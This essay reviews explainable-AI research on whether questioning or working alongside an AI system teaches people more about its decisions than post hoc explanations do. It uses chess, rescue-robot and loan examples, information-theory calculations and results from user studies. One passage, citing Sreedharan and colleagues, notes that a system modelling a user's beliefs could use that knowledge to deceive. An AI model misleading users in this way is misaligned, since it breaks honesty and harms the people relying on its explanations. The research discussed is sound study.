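# Whether working with an AI system teaches people more about its decisions than explanations after the fact

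## What it means to understand an AI system's decisions

Explainable AI is a research field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Much of the field's work concerns explanations that people read after a decision. People also learn about AI systems by trying different inputs, playing games with them, or working alongside them. A loan officer who must defend a decision, or a rescue worker who must guess which way a robot will go, could in principle learn in any of these ways. Which way teaches more depends on what counts as understanding, and researchers have defined it differently.

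### Three ways to learn about one move

In an invented example, a chess engine (a program that analyses positions and picks moves) is playing White and moves a knight from f3 back to g1, its starting square. To most players this looks like a waste of time. A player who wants to know why the engine did it has three options.

She can read an annotation in which a commentator writes that the knight stood in front of a pawn, that the pawn can now advance, and that the knight will come out again by way of e2. This is a post hoc explanation, an account of a decision given after it is made. She cannot ask the annotation questions. It may also be wrong about the engine, because the commentator's reason would justify the move but may have played no part in the engine's calculations. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision, and a post hoc explanation can be clear and sensible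 without being faithful. Computer scientists also use "post hoc" in a slightly different sense. In *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, Chromik (2021) contrasts post hoc methods for studying how a finished model's outputs vary with its inputs with models simple enough for a person to follow directly. He notes that post hoc methods are typically not claimed to describe the exact mechanism.

The player can instead question the engine. She can move the knight to d2, or leave it on f3 and castle, and see how the engine's assessment changes and which reply it gives for Black. In this kind of interactive explanation, she can question the explanation, adjust it or ask for it again, but she and the engine share no task. She decides what to look at, and a misunderstanding has no consequences for her.

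A chess player can also play as the engine's partner. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes two forms of team chess in which she could do this. In "hand and brain", one partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other chooses which knight to move and where. In the tag-team form, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it, and the partners may not consult. If her engine partner has just moved the knight to g1, she may have to make the next move herself. This is joint work, in which a person and an AI system act towards one result. The paper's experiments used programs that imitate weak human players as the junior partners, so they do not show what a person would learn. But the paper does describe how players commonly adopt a move that an engine recommends and then cannot follow it up. Hamade and colleagues call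 a strong agent's action interpretable only if a weaker agent can find an effective way to continue from it. A well-written annotation of a move can still leave the reader unable to continue from it.

Research papers do not always distinguish questioning an AI system from working with it. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) lists "Human-AI Collaboration" as a keyword, although the people in its robot-teaching experiment only studied and queried simulated robots. The difference affects what people learn, because a questioner chooses which situations to ask about and may never think of the revealing ones, whereas in joint work the task determines the situations, whether or not they are informative.

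### What an explanation contains

A chess engine's own output is a sparse explanation, consisting of an evaluation and a suggested line of play. The evaluation is a number for how good the position is for one side, based on the engine's search of possible continuations. Engines traditionally counted in pawns, so +1.0 meant an advantage worth one pawn. The developers of Stockfish, a widely used engine, have since tied the number to results, so +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means that both sides have equal chances and a draw is nearly certain. The line of play, or variation, is the sequence of moves the search found best for both sides, in this case perhaps the knight's retreat, a reply by Black, and the advance of the pawn.

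If the evaluation falls from +0.6 to +0.2 when the player tries castling instead, she learns roughly how much higher the retreat scores in the engine's search, but not why. The line helps more, and it is more likely to be faithful than a commentator's guess because it comes from the engine's own search. But it leaves out the many branches the search rejected, which often contain the reason for a move. Some moves may have no short reason. Hamade and colleagues point out that computer scientists believe evaluating game trees is, in general, outside the class of problems known as NP, which means roughly that a correct verdict on a position need not have a proof that can be checked quickly.

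Three other kinds of post hoc explanation recur in experiments outside chess. One is the feature-based explanation, which lists the inputs that counted and how much each one counted. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, showed people a program's estimates of the risk that a borrower would default. The starting point was 32%, the share of defaults in the data, and for one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points. If the applicant's other details together raised it by 15 points, the estimate would be 32 − 7 + 15 = 40%. These contributions are Shapley values, calculated with a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among contributors. Together with the starting point, they always add up to the prediction. The sum doesn't show how features interact, which can make a detail matter greatly for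 one applicant and very little for another.

An example-based explanation shows similar cases and what the program decided in them. A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, a loan applicant who was rejected would have been approved with a clean credit record. All three kinds of explanation could apply to the knight's retreat. A feature-based explanation would give a weight to the blocked pawn, and an example-based one would show other games in which the engine made the same retreat. A counterfactual might be that the engine would have left the knight where it was if the pawn had already been on f4.

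It is not clear which of these kinds of explanation works best. In the loan study *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), eleven participants said examples made it quick and easy to compare applications, while ten wanted to know more about why particular attributes were weighted as they were. These are opinions; tests of understanding have given mixed results. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactual and feature-based explanations improved tested understanding. In another, by Hase and Bansal, only LIME, a feature-based method, had an effect, and only on tabular data. An experiment showing that working with a system teaches people more than a list of features does would therefore not show that it teaches them more than a good counterfactual.

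### Four meanings of "understanding"

Researchers have used "understanding" an AI system to mean being able to predict its next action, state its goals or rules, know when it makes mistakes, or do the task better oneself. A person can have any one of these abilities without the others.

Prediction is the easiest to define. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Qian and Unhelkar measure a person's knowledge of a policy as the share of situations in which the person's guess matches the agent's action:

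K = (1/|S|) × (number of situations in S where the guess matches the action)

S is the set of situations and |S| is how many there are, so K runs from 0 (no guess matches) to 1 (every guess matches). Suppose a player sees ten positions from the engine's games, writes down the move she expects in each, and gets six right, for a score of 6/10 = 0.6. Now suppose five of the ten were simple recaptures, where Black has just taken a piece and almost anyone would take back, and she got all five. She got only one of the other five right, so her score on those is 1/5 = 0.2. How informative a prediction test is therefore depends on which situations the tester chooses, and in chess no tester could use them all. The tester also needs to compare the score with what guessing would produce. If each question offers four possible actions, a person who knows nothing will score about 0.25.

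In games of skill, a strong player can predict many of an engine's moves by naming the move she would play herself. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) provides some evidence for this, although it measured how often engines matched human moves rather than the reverse. An engine with a search depth of 15 agreed with players rated 1900 five percentage points more often than with much weaker players rated 1100. A player's prediction score may therefore rise a little because she has improved at chess, even if she has learned nothing about the particular engine.

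People can state a system's goals without being able to predict its decisions. Anyone can say that a chess engine picks the move with the best prospects of winning. This is true but almost no help in predicting the retreat to g1. Conversely, someone who has memorised an engine's usual opening can predict its first ten moves without being able to explain any of them, and can lose the game soon afterwards.

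A word game illustrates what it means to know when a system errs. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) studied WordBot, a program that gives a human partner one-word hints towards a secret word. They judged 35% of its hints to be bad when the word was a place, compared with 11% when it had to do with food. For "Paris", the hints were "city", "usa" and "plant". A partner who has noticed this pattern can distrust hints about places without being able to predict them. A description of the technology would not have revealed the weakness, since WordBot had access to a database that included the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. People who lack this kind of knowledge are prone to overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong.

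Whether a decision is an error can depend on who has to deal with the consequences. A chess move that is best when an engine plays alone can be a poor one when a weaker partner has to make the next move. In the team games of Hamade and colleagues, the superhuman engine Leela scored less than half the points against engines that took their weaker partner into account, even though those engines lost most of their ordinary games against Leela.

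Many learners mainly want to get better at the task. A player might study a chess engine's games for a year and become stronger, yet still be baffled by some of its moves, because she learned the ideas she could use and passed over the rest. Some experiments nevertheless use skill to measure understanding. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to pick the best ages for claiming US Social Security benefits in hypothetical cases, and used their accuracy on later cases to measure their mental model. The program's answers defined what was correct, so doing the task well was the same as predicting the program. When a program makes mistakes, or a position offers several good moves, a person can do the task well without being able to predict what the program will do.

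### Mental models and self-reports

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system behaves and why, right or wrong. Gero and colleagues distinguish it from a conceptual model, which an expert builds slowly and deliberately, whereas users form mental models quickly and often without noticing. Donald Norman, whose work on design they draw on, observed that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people value them more for their usefulness than their accuracy.

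Qian and Unhelkar express this idea mathematically. A person holds several hypotheses about the policy, each with some probability, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action she observes. The new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability it gave to the action. Suppose the chess player thinks it equally likely that the knight went back to free the pawn or to guard the king. She expects the pawn to advance next with probability 0.6 if the aim was to free it, and 0.2 if the aim was to guard the king. The pawn then advances. The products are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the pawn hypothesis now has a probability of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Real people update their beliefs less neatly, but the model does capture the danger that, if none of her hypotheses is right, further evidence may only make her more confident in a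 wrong one.

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, and asking people how well they understand a system is easy but not enough. In an online study by Chromik and colleagues, 107 people rated their understanding of the loan program from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.33 when they had seen only its predictions and 4.75 after they had explored the feature-based explanations. They then answered eight questions about what the program would predict. Their average rating was 4.63 after the test and fell to 3.64 once they saw their results. On average they answered 2.66 questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from random guessing. Some of the final drop may be disappointment at a low score, but the scores suggest that the earlier ratings were too high. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

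Satisfaction with a system is also a poor guide to how well people understand it. Shymanski and colleagues gave one group real explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to raise the monthly payments. Another group read empty explanations, which said little more than that the best age was the best age. Both groups were equally satisfied with the program. In the test that followed, the group with real explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, and the group with empty ones by 3.05. A third group, which had received no explanations, missed by 2.87 years, which was not statistically significantly different from the result for the group with real explanations.

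Self-reports can also be too low. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding the same before and after they saw explanations, yet said in conversation that it had improved. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they judged themselves by a higher standard. This makes it hard to compare explanations with joint work using ratings alone. Losing a game alongside an engine gives a player something like a test result, which reading annotations does not. The player may well rate their understanding lower than a reader does despite knowing more, and only testing both would show this.

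## What interaction can and cannot teach in principle

A person who questions an AI system or works with it has a clear advantage over someone who reads an explanation, because she knows what she is unsure about and can test it, while the writer of an explanation usually has to guess what the reader is unsure about. In simple cases, one can calculate the size of this advantage. The calculation suggests that much of it comes from the choice of example, and a well-informed teacher could choose the same example for her.

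### Testing a doubt

The simulated rescue robot in Qian and Unhelkar's experiment moves over a grid of 100 squares that may contain a fire, debris, a patient, a hospital and a pond. At each step it goes up, down, left or right. Suppose a first responder has three guesses about how the robot behaves and thinks them equally likely: it deals with the fire first, does the nearest task first, or picks up the patient first.

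Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely possibilities amount to 1 bit, and three amount to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The responder now watches the robot in a scene where the fire is also the nearest task and the patient lies the other way. Two of her three guesses predict a move towards the fire, so she expects one with probability 2/3. If it happens, Bayes' rule eliminates the patient guess and leaves the other two at 1/2 each, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the robot turns towards the patient instead, only one guess survives and no uncertainty remains. Before she looks, the information she can expect to gain is

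1.585 − (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0) ≈ 0.92 bits

Suppose the debris is nearest to the robot, on its left, with the fire further away above it and the patient further away to its right. Each guess predicts a different first step, so she can tell which is right from a single step, gaining the full 1.58 bits. A scene with only a fire would teach her nothing, since all three guesses predict the same move. If she can set up scenes herself, she can start with the most informative one.

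Choosing which cases to ask about reduces the number of questions a person needs, and the reduction grows with the number of possibilities. *Self-Directed Learning* (Gureckis and Markant, 2012) reviews research on people and machines that choose what information to see next, and illustrates the point with the search for a threshold. If a loan program approves everyone above a certain income, someone who wants to locate the cut-off to within 1% of the possible range can ask about the middle of the range, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on. She needs seven questions, because 2⁷ = 128. With applicants drawn at random, she would need on the order of a hundred, since most of them fall far from the cut-off and add nothing to what she knows.

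Watching alone also cannot answer some questions, however long it goes on. If applicants with many dependents always have low incomes too, nobody can tell from the program's past decisions which of the two it penalises. Changing the number of dependents while keeping income the same would show which. A counterfactual explanation reports the result of such a change, but someone else has chosen which change to report.

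People use this freedom, though imperfectly. Gureckis and Markant describe their own experiment, in which people who chose which examples to see learned new visual categories better than people who saw random ones, apparently because they skipped examples they could already classify with confidence. People are less good at finding the single best test. Markant, Settles and Gureckis (2016), in *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*, argue that people prefer to resolve their doubts locally, for instance between two possibilities at a time. This habit can require few extra scenes. If the responder used only scenes that distinguished one of her guesses from the other two, she would need 1 + 2/3 ≈ 1.67 scenes on average instead of one.

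### A teacher could show the same scene

The calculation does not depend on who chose the scene. A teacher who knew the responder's three guesses could show her the scene with the debris, the fire and the patient in different directions, and she would gain the same 1.58 bits without asking for it. If interaction helps only because it leads to better examples, an explanation built around those examples should teach just as much.

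Psychologists use a yoked design to test whether choosing what to see helps people learn. One person chooses, and a second person sees the same sequence without choosing. In an experiment by Sobel and Kushnir, adults worked out how four coloured lights on a virtual circuit board controlled one another. Those who switched the lights themselves learned the connections better than yoked participants who watched the same switching or copied it. MacDonald and Frank (2016) likewise found that people learned an abstract concept better from active than from passive training.

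Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, offer an explanation for these results that fits the teacher's case quite well, even though the choosers' advantage with identical information seems to count against it. People choose examples to test their own guesses, and those examples may be of little use to somebody with different guesses. Suppose the responder is now deciding only between "fire first" and "nearest first", and gains 1 bit by asking for a scene with debris close by and a fire far away. Her yoked partner is already sure that the fire comes first, and wants to know whether the debris or the patient comes second. He learns nothing from the same scene, whereas a teacher who knew his doubts would have picked another one. In Markant and Gureckis's experiment, the size of the difference also depended on the structure of the problem.

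Choosing may also help people learn. *Autonomy in learning* reports that having a choice improved people's memory in every condition tested, though less when outcomes were hard to predict. Gureckis and Markant warn that yoked participants, who see examples someone else chose, may be less engaged or slower to direct their attention. If a teacher made all the choices, learners would lose any such benefit, however good the examples.

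A good enough teacher can still choose what to study much better than the learner can. In a 1972 study by Atkinson, people learned 84 German–English word pairs. Those who chose what to study next later recalled 58%, while those whose study was directed by a model of their memory recalled 79%. But vocabulary suits this kind of teaching, because everyone is learning the same list and the program only has to estimate which words each person remembers. A teacher of an AI system's behaviour must estimate what the learner wrongly believes, which could be almost anything.

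Qian and Unhelkar's teaching program shows how hard it is to match examples to what a user already believes. For a rescue robot, the program tracks 25 guesses a user might have about how the robot weighs its goals, and searches for the sequence of examples that should raise the user's knowledge most. The guesses come from shuffling the weights that the robot's designers gave those goals, not from users. Qian and Unhelkar considered surveying users beforehand, but people's ideas are difficult to translate into mathematics. They also considered having users demonstrate what they expected the robot to do, but that might take too much data. If a responder's actual guess is not among the 25, the program will choose examples that suit a different guess.

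A teacher does have one advantage over a learner who chooses her own examples. In an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum, children heard a new word applied to four objects. They extended the word only to nearly identical things when a knowledgeable adult had picked the objects, but more widely when they had picked the same objects themselves. They seem to have reasoned that an adult who wanted to show a broad category would have picked more varied examples. Similarly, a responder who knows that an expert selected her four scenes can draw conclusions from the selection that she could not draw if she had chosen the scenes herself.

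Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, propose that an AI system should be an informed teacher about itself. It would keep a model of what the user believes about it, compare that with its actual goals and abilities, and explain the differences. Language models that build a picture of their user could in principle do some of this. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a system could use the same knowledge of a user's beliefs to deceive, so it also has to be honest.

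### Explanation as a social exchange

When people explain things to each other, the explainer usually learns of the listener's doubts from the listener's questions. This idea is central to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), an influential survey that brought research on explanation from philosophy and psychology into computer science. Miller argues that explanation transfers knowledge within a conversation or other interaction, and that the explainer adapts it to what they think the listener already believes. He takes much of this from the psychologist Denis Hilton, who distinguished finding the cause of an event from explaining it to someone. A person can find a cause alone, but explaining means closing a particular gap in someone else's knowledge, so a true cause outside that gap doesn't help.

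Miller's survey also concludes that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. When the responder asks why the robot went to the fire instead of the closer debris, she reveals that she expected it to do the nearest task first. The explainer can answer that the fire has priority over the debris, and can leave out the pond, the hospital and everything else that shaped the route. The explainer learns from her question which of her guesses needs correcting, something the teacher in the previous calculation had to know in advance.

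Miller describes two experiments that show why this matters. Slugoski and colleagues gave people a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to a partner. People concentrated on what the partner did not already know, either about George or about the circumstances of the fight. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied, either 3 or 31 a week. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme in both cases. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when people learned that the facts had been picked at random, which suggests that they normally assume a speaker mentions only what is relevant. A long list of features attached to an AI system's decision may similarly leave a reader with a less clear understanding of it, although neither experiment involved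 an AI system.

The conversational view closely fits the rescue robot example. In a formal definition by Halpern and Pearl, a listener considers a set of situations possible, and an explanation rules some out until only one cause of the event remains. One sentence can rule out far more than one observed step. Four tasks can be ranked in 24 different orders, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 24 ≈ 4.58 bits. A single step in one of four directions supplies at most 2 bits, so someone learning from single steps needs at least three well-chosen ones. The sentence "Fire, debris, patient, hospital, and never through the pond" gives the whole order and the rule about the pond. Explanation therefore has an advantage over any amount of watching, provided that the sentence is true, the listener believes it, and the system's behaviour can be described that briefly. The robot's behaviour can be,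 because its designers wrote the priorities down. Many AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and nobody has a comparable list for them.

Because listeners can overestimate how well they understand, the philosopher Douglas Walton proposed that an explanatory dialogue should end with an examination. The explainer asks new questions to test whether the listener can apply the explanation rather than just repeat it. For the robot, it would be enough to ask the listener to predict what it will do in a new scene.

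Miller's argument best supports letting people ask questions. It gives no reason to think that sharing a task with an AI system is better than questioning it, and its evidence comes mostly from people explaining things to other people. Miller does expect people to need fewer explanations as they interact with a system, and to find unprompted ones increasingly distracting, because they should build a better mental model of it and meet fewer surprises.

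In a later paper, *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller argues that people often ignore an AI system's recommendations and explanations, or follow them blindly, because recommendations take control away from the person deciding and don't fit the way people make decisions. People think of a few likely options and look for evidence about each. He suggests that the system give evidence for and against whatever option the user proposes, without necessarily recommending one. Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than they did with recommendations and explanations, though they rejected good advice slightly more often. This approach also takes more mental effort, according to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025).

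This proposal, however, concerns a different kind of learning. Miller distinguishes two questions that a doctor using a diagnostic program has to answer: what is wrong with the patient, and why the program produced its output. Evidence for and against a diagnosis helps answer the first question. A doctor could use it to make better diagnoses and still be unable to predict what the program would conclude about the next case.

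### Doubts the learner does not have

The calculation that made the responder's scene look perfect covered only her three guesses, and none of them mentioned the pond, which the robot always avoids. After watching the robot head for the fire, she gives "fire first" a probability of 1. She will still be wrong about every scene in which the straight path to the fire crosses the pond, and she won't think to set one up, because she has no doubts left to resolve.

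Systems that only answer questions work well if users know what they do not know, but Qian and Unhelkar object that users may not. Gureckis and Markant argue more strongly that learners who cannot represent an idea will never discover it by choosing their own examples, and that a mistaken first impression can lead them to gather evidence that does not correct it. Similarly, learning algorithms that select their own data collect badly biased samples when the truth lies outside the possibilities they consider. Markant (2019), in *Effects of Biased Hypothesis Generation on Self-Directed Category Learning*, adds that evidence for the benefits of self-directed learning outside the laboratory is mixed.

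People may not test their guesses fairly, even when one of them is right. In the two experiments in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants made simple visual judgements, and those who could choose what to look at sampled more of the evidence for the answer they already favoured. This uneven sampling affected their next choice only when they had controlled it themselves. If this bias appears even in judgements that people don't care about, a user with a firm opinion of an AI system probably has it too.

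Control may therefore do little to help a beginner. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues suggest in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026) that people may need hypotheses about a system before they can make good use of an interface that lets them adjust its explanations. A beginner might do better to start with examples or a description from someone who knows the system, and ask questions afterwards. Gureckis and Markant recommend a similar order when early misconceptions are likely.

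Unlike questioning, a shared task can produce surprises that neither the learner nor a teacher thought to arrange. On a real rescue, there will eventually be a pond between the robot and the fire, and the responder will be surprised when the robot goes around it. Miller describes surprise as the usual start of the search for an explanation, because people form new guesses when an event does not fit their mental model.

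### What a shared task leaves out

How many surprises it produces depends on which situations the team gets into. Suppose an AI partner can face 100 different situations, of which 10 arise 90% of the time and the other 90 share the remaining 10% equally. After many games, a human partner can predict what it will do in all 10 of the common situations and in 18 of the rest. During play, the proportion of its actions that she predicts correctly is

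0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × (18/90) = 0.92

If every situation counts equally, as in Qian and Unhelkar's formula for a person's knowledge, she scores (10 + 18)/100 = 0.28. Both figures are correct, but 92% is the useful one if she will keep playing the same game with the same partner. If she has to decide whether the system is fit for a new job, where the rare situations may be common, 28% is a much better measure of how little she knows.

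The example is a little unfair to her, since it treats each situation as a separate fact to learn. People generalise, and a partner who realises that the robot avoids water has learned about hundreds of scenes at once. Explaining each decision afterwards has the same limit as joint work. The reader still sees the same 10 situations nine times out of ten, and may do no better on the others. Only explanations that go beyond the decisions actually made, such as counterfactuals or a general statement of the rule, avoid this limit.

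Rare behaviour is harder still to learn by taking part. If an AI partner does something strange in 1 game in 1,000, the probability that a person has never seen it after 300 games is

(1 − 1/1,000)³⁰⁰ = 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

If a flaw appears in 1 game in 1,000, a player still has a 0.37 chance of not having seen it after 1,000 games, and she would have to play about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Three hundred uneventful games would very probably have revealed a flaw that appears in 1 game in 100, but they give little assurance about anything much rarer. A tester who suspected a particular flaw could find it in an afternoon by setting up the right position. Strong Go programs had a weakness that ordinary play had not revealed.

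A human partner could in principle run such tests during a game, but she is usually trying to win. Gureckis and Markant discuss this conflict as the choice between exploring and exploiting, like a diner choosing between a favourite restaurant and an unknown one that might be better. Suppose the team wins 60% of its games when she plays normally. An odd move that would reveal how her partner reacts lowers the chance of winning that game to 50%, but what she learns would raise it to 65% in later games. The test reduces expected wins by 0.10 in that game and adds 0.05 in each later one, so it is worthwhile only if she expects to play more than two further games with the same partner. In practice she has to decide without knowing what she will learn or whether it will be useful.

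The human has even less reason to investigate the rare situations. In the example with 100 situations, each of the 90 uncommon ones comes up in about 0.11% of cases. Learning what her partner does in one more of them would raise her score over all situations by one percentage point, but her score during play by only about a tenth of a point. *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning* (Braunlich and Love, 2021) models people as gathering information until its expected cost exceeds its expected benefit. A human who behaved this way would stop investigating at around 92%, which would be the right choice if she only wanted to win.

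Qian and Unhelkar observe that designers usually build AI partners to finish the task quickly or score well, not to make their behaviour clear to people. Some of the systems that Sreedharan and colleagues describe do take people into account, by choosing actions that match what the human expects. That should make teamwork smoother, but it may also remove some of the surprises from which a person would have learned. In a practice session where nothing depends on the result, she could try odd moves and unlikely positions. But she would then be testing the system more than working with it, and would again have to think of the right things to try.

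## Experiments with explanations that people can adjust or query

If people learn more from examples they choose themselves, someone who can adjust an explanation should understand an AI system better than someone who reads a fixed one. An experiment on university admissions found this effect, but most later experiments did not. In the admissions study, the people who could adjust the explanation also had access to more information and took more time, so the ability to adjust it may not be what improved their understanding.

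### Changing an application to see what happens

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues asked 199 people online to study an algorithm that judged applications to a master's programme. The researchers used a public university's statistics to invent applicants with fifteen attributes each, such as test scores. The algorithm put every applicant into one of four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". It was a linear model, which multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

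Most participants used one of four displays. Two were interactive and let participants change an applicant's attributes to see whether the decision changed. The other two were fixed and only let them scroll through ready-made profiles. One display of each kind also had a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the total, with marks showing where the decision changed. A control group saw only a list of the attributes the program considered.

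Everyone then answered 12 questions. In some, they predicted how the program would classify a new applicant, and in others, they chose which of several changes would most improve an applicant's chances. Three questions concerned attributes whose names the researchers had hidden. Most people would guess that better grades help, so a correct answer about grades reveals little about what they have learned, but they can't guess the effect of "Unnamed Attribute 1" from its name.

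The averages below follow from the regression results in the paper. The minutes include both studying the display and answering the questions.

| Display | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only (control) | 4.63 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.18 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles with bar chart | 5.97 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable profiles | 6.94 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable profiles with bar chart | 7.50 | 11.9 |

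Cheng and colleagues put the advantage of the interactive displays at about two questions (2.06) and 4.75 minutes. Those figures seem to use a baseline that mixes the control group with the people who saw fixed profiles. Comparing the interactive displays with the fixed profiles alone gives 6.94 − 5.18 = 1.76 questions without the bar chart and 7.50 − 5.97 = 1.53 with it, and a little over four minutes in both cases. The gain in questions is still considerable on a 12-question test. Cheng and colleagues also report that all four displays improved significantly on the control group, but in their own regression the fixed profiles without a chart did not.

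People who used the interactive displays also rated their understanding about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. The bar chart improved people's scores but not their ratings. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may be because the chart showed people how complicated the program was. They found no evidence that the benefit of either feature depended on a person's education or technical knowledge.

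None of the displays changed how much people trusted the program, and the participants' comments help explain why. Some were uneasy about a machine making the final decision at all, and one pointed out that an applicant can argue their case to an admissions officer but not to an algorithm. Understanding how the program weighs test scores doesn't address these objections.

### More information and more time

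People with adjustable profiles could find out things that the others could not, because only they could change one attribute at a time. The fixed display without a bar chart contained 20 profiles, chosen at random from each of the four decision groups, and two such applicants usually differ in many attributes at once. The study therefore lacked information parity, in which all groups can obtain the same information and differ only in how they obtain it.

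The bar charts reduced this inequality. In a linear model, each attribute's contribution is its value times its weight, so a careful reader could work out the weights from the charts. Suppose a test score of 150 contributes 30 units to one applicant's total, and a score of 165 contributes 33 units to another's. Each point must then be worth 3/15 = 0.2 units. In principle, the fixed charts contained most of the information about the program, yet people with adjustable profiles still answered 1.53 more questions correctly. People with adjustable profiles and no chart even did better than people with fixed profiles and a chart, by about one question, although Cheng and colleagues report no test of that difference. Extra information therefore probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, though few people would do the arithmetic, and a weight they have to calculate is much less useful than an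 answer on the screen.

Extra time could explain more of the gain than it first appears. Compared with the control group, people who used the four displays gained between 0.41 and 0.52 correct answers for each extra minute they spent, and the two interactive displays had the lowest rates. This is roughly what one would expect if people learned at a similar speed from every display but spent longer with the interactive ones. People with the fixed displays could also have taken longer, but chose not to. Keeping people at a task longer is a benefit of interactivity, but it is different from teaching them more in the same time.

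The scores may also have been higher because people could use the display during the quiz. Cheng and colleagues describe the time they measured as spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions", which suggests that the display may have been open. If so, someone with an adjustable profile could have entered the applicant from a question and read off the program's decision without learning anything. An average of about 7 out of 12 implies that most people did not do this consistently, if they could do it at all.

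### Greater satisfaction, similar scores

Giving people more to explore does not always improve their scores. In *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) had 80 people advise a fictional customer on the price a program had set for her car insurance. All of them saw cards showing how much each of her details raised or lowered the price. Half could also re-sort the cards and open pages showing what she would pay if one detail were different. In the paper's illustration, a customer who pays €187.22 would pay €143.91 with a Citroën Saxo and €236.81 with a Mercedes. Separately, half of the participants received written background, such as how the program worked and why an insurer cares about each detail.

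People who had neither the interactive pages nor the written background answered 14.37 of 22 questions correctly on average. The average was 14.32 for people who had only the interactive pages, 15.90 for those who had only the background, and 15.05 for those who had both. The interactive pages made people more satisfied with the explanations but did not improve their understanding. The background, a few paragraphs of ordinary explanation, also increased satisfaction and seems to have helped understanding more than the interactive pages did, though its effect on understanding fell just short of statistical significance.

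The test may have missed some of what participants learned by exploring. They had to judge whether a detail affected Marianne's price, whether the effect was positive, and whether it would probably be different for another customer. The basic cards already answered many of these questions, and participants could look at them during the test. People who had studied the alternative prices might have done better on a test that required them to predict what the program would charge someone else. Bove and colleagues show that satisfaction can rise without an improvement in tested understanding, but their results are weaker evidence of what people could learn by exploring.

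*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, with three tasks and 1,296 people in each. In two tasks, participants used criminal defendants' records to predict whether a person would violate the terms of pretrial release or reoffend within two years. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Some people saw a program's prediction with the important features highlighted. Others could also change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

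People with interactive explanations didn't make more accurate decisions than people with fixed ones in any of the tasks, but in the two tasks about defendants they were more likely to say that the program's help was useful. Accuracy in these tasks doesn't measure how well people understood the program, because a person who could predict its every output would still need to know when to overrule it. In the pretrial task, the program was right about 68% of the time on defendants similar to those it had learned from, compared with 61% for people working alone. People who had interactive explanations throughout that task agreed with the program most often, although the researchers had expected such explanations to make people more critical of it.

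Liu and colleagues also warn that interactive explanations may magnify people's biases. After the experiment, they asked participants in the defendant tasks which three features had most influenced their own predictions. In the pretrial task, people who had used interactive explanations chose age and type of offence more often than other participants, and previous convictions less often. In the reoffending task, they chose race and sex more often.

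The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from an exploratory analysis of what people said had influenced them, and race was among the three features most closely correlated with the outcome in the reoffending data. People may also have learned something true about the program. A participant who moves the age slider and sees the prediction change learns that the program uses age, and may then give age more weight herself. Researchers cannot tell from the survey whether this happened or whether she was already prejudiced. If it did happen, interactive explanations would be teaching people how the program makes predictions while also encouraging them to copy its worst flaws.

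Before the main experiment, the researchers watched 15 people think aloud while working through the tasks. Most either left the controls alone or played with them excessively. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another experimented during the first few examples, then stopped after seeing enough of where the program's decisions changed.

### Twenty-five examples each

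Qian and Unhelkar limited the number of examples instead of the time. They had 24 people at Rice University learn the policies of three simulated robots from 25 examples per robot. The robots were the rescue robot, a navigation robot that went to the nearest odd-numbered door, and a recycling robot that picked items off a conveyor belt. Each example showed a scene and the action the robot took in it. For one robot, an algorithm chose all the examples. For another, the participant set up the scenes, and for the remaining robot she could divide her 25 examples between the two methods. The researchers varied the order of the methods, so eight people used each method with each robot.

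The test had 20 multiple-choice questions about what the robot would do next. Half used random scenes and half used scenes the researchers had picked. Participants also ranked the robot's goals. Overall, they predicted 75% of the actions correctly. Many people found the recycling robot intuitive, even though it could face about 80,000 different situations. The navigation robot could face only 400, but a number of people found it the hardest, apparently because it did unexpected things, such as driving backwards.

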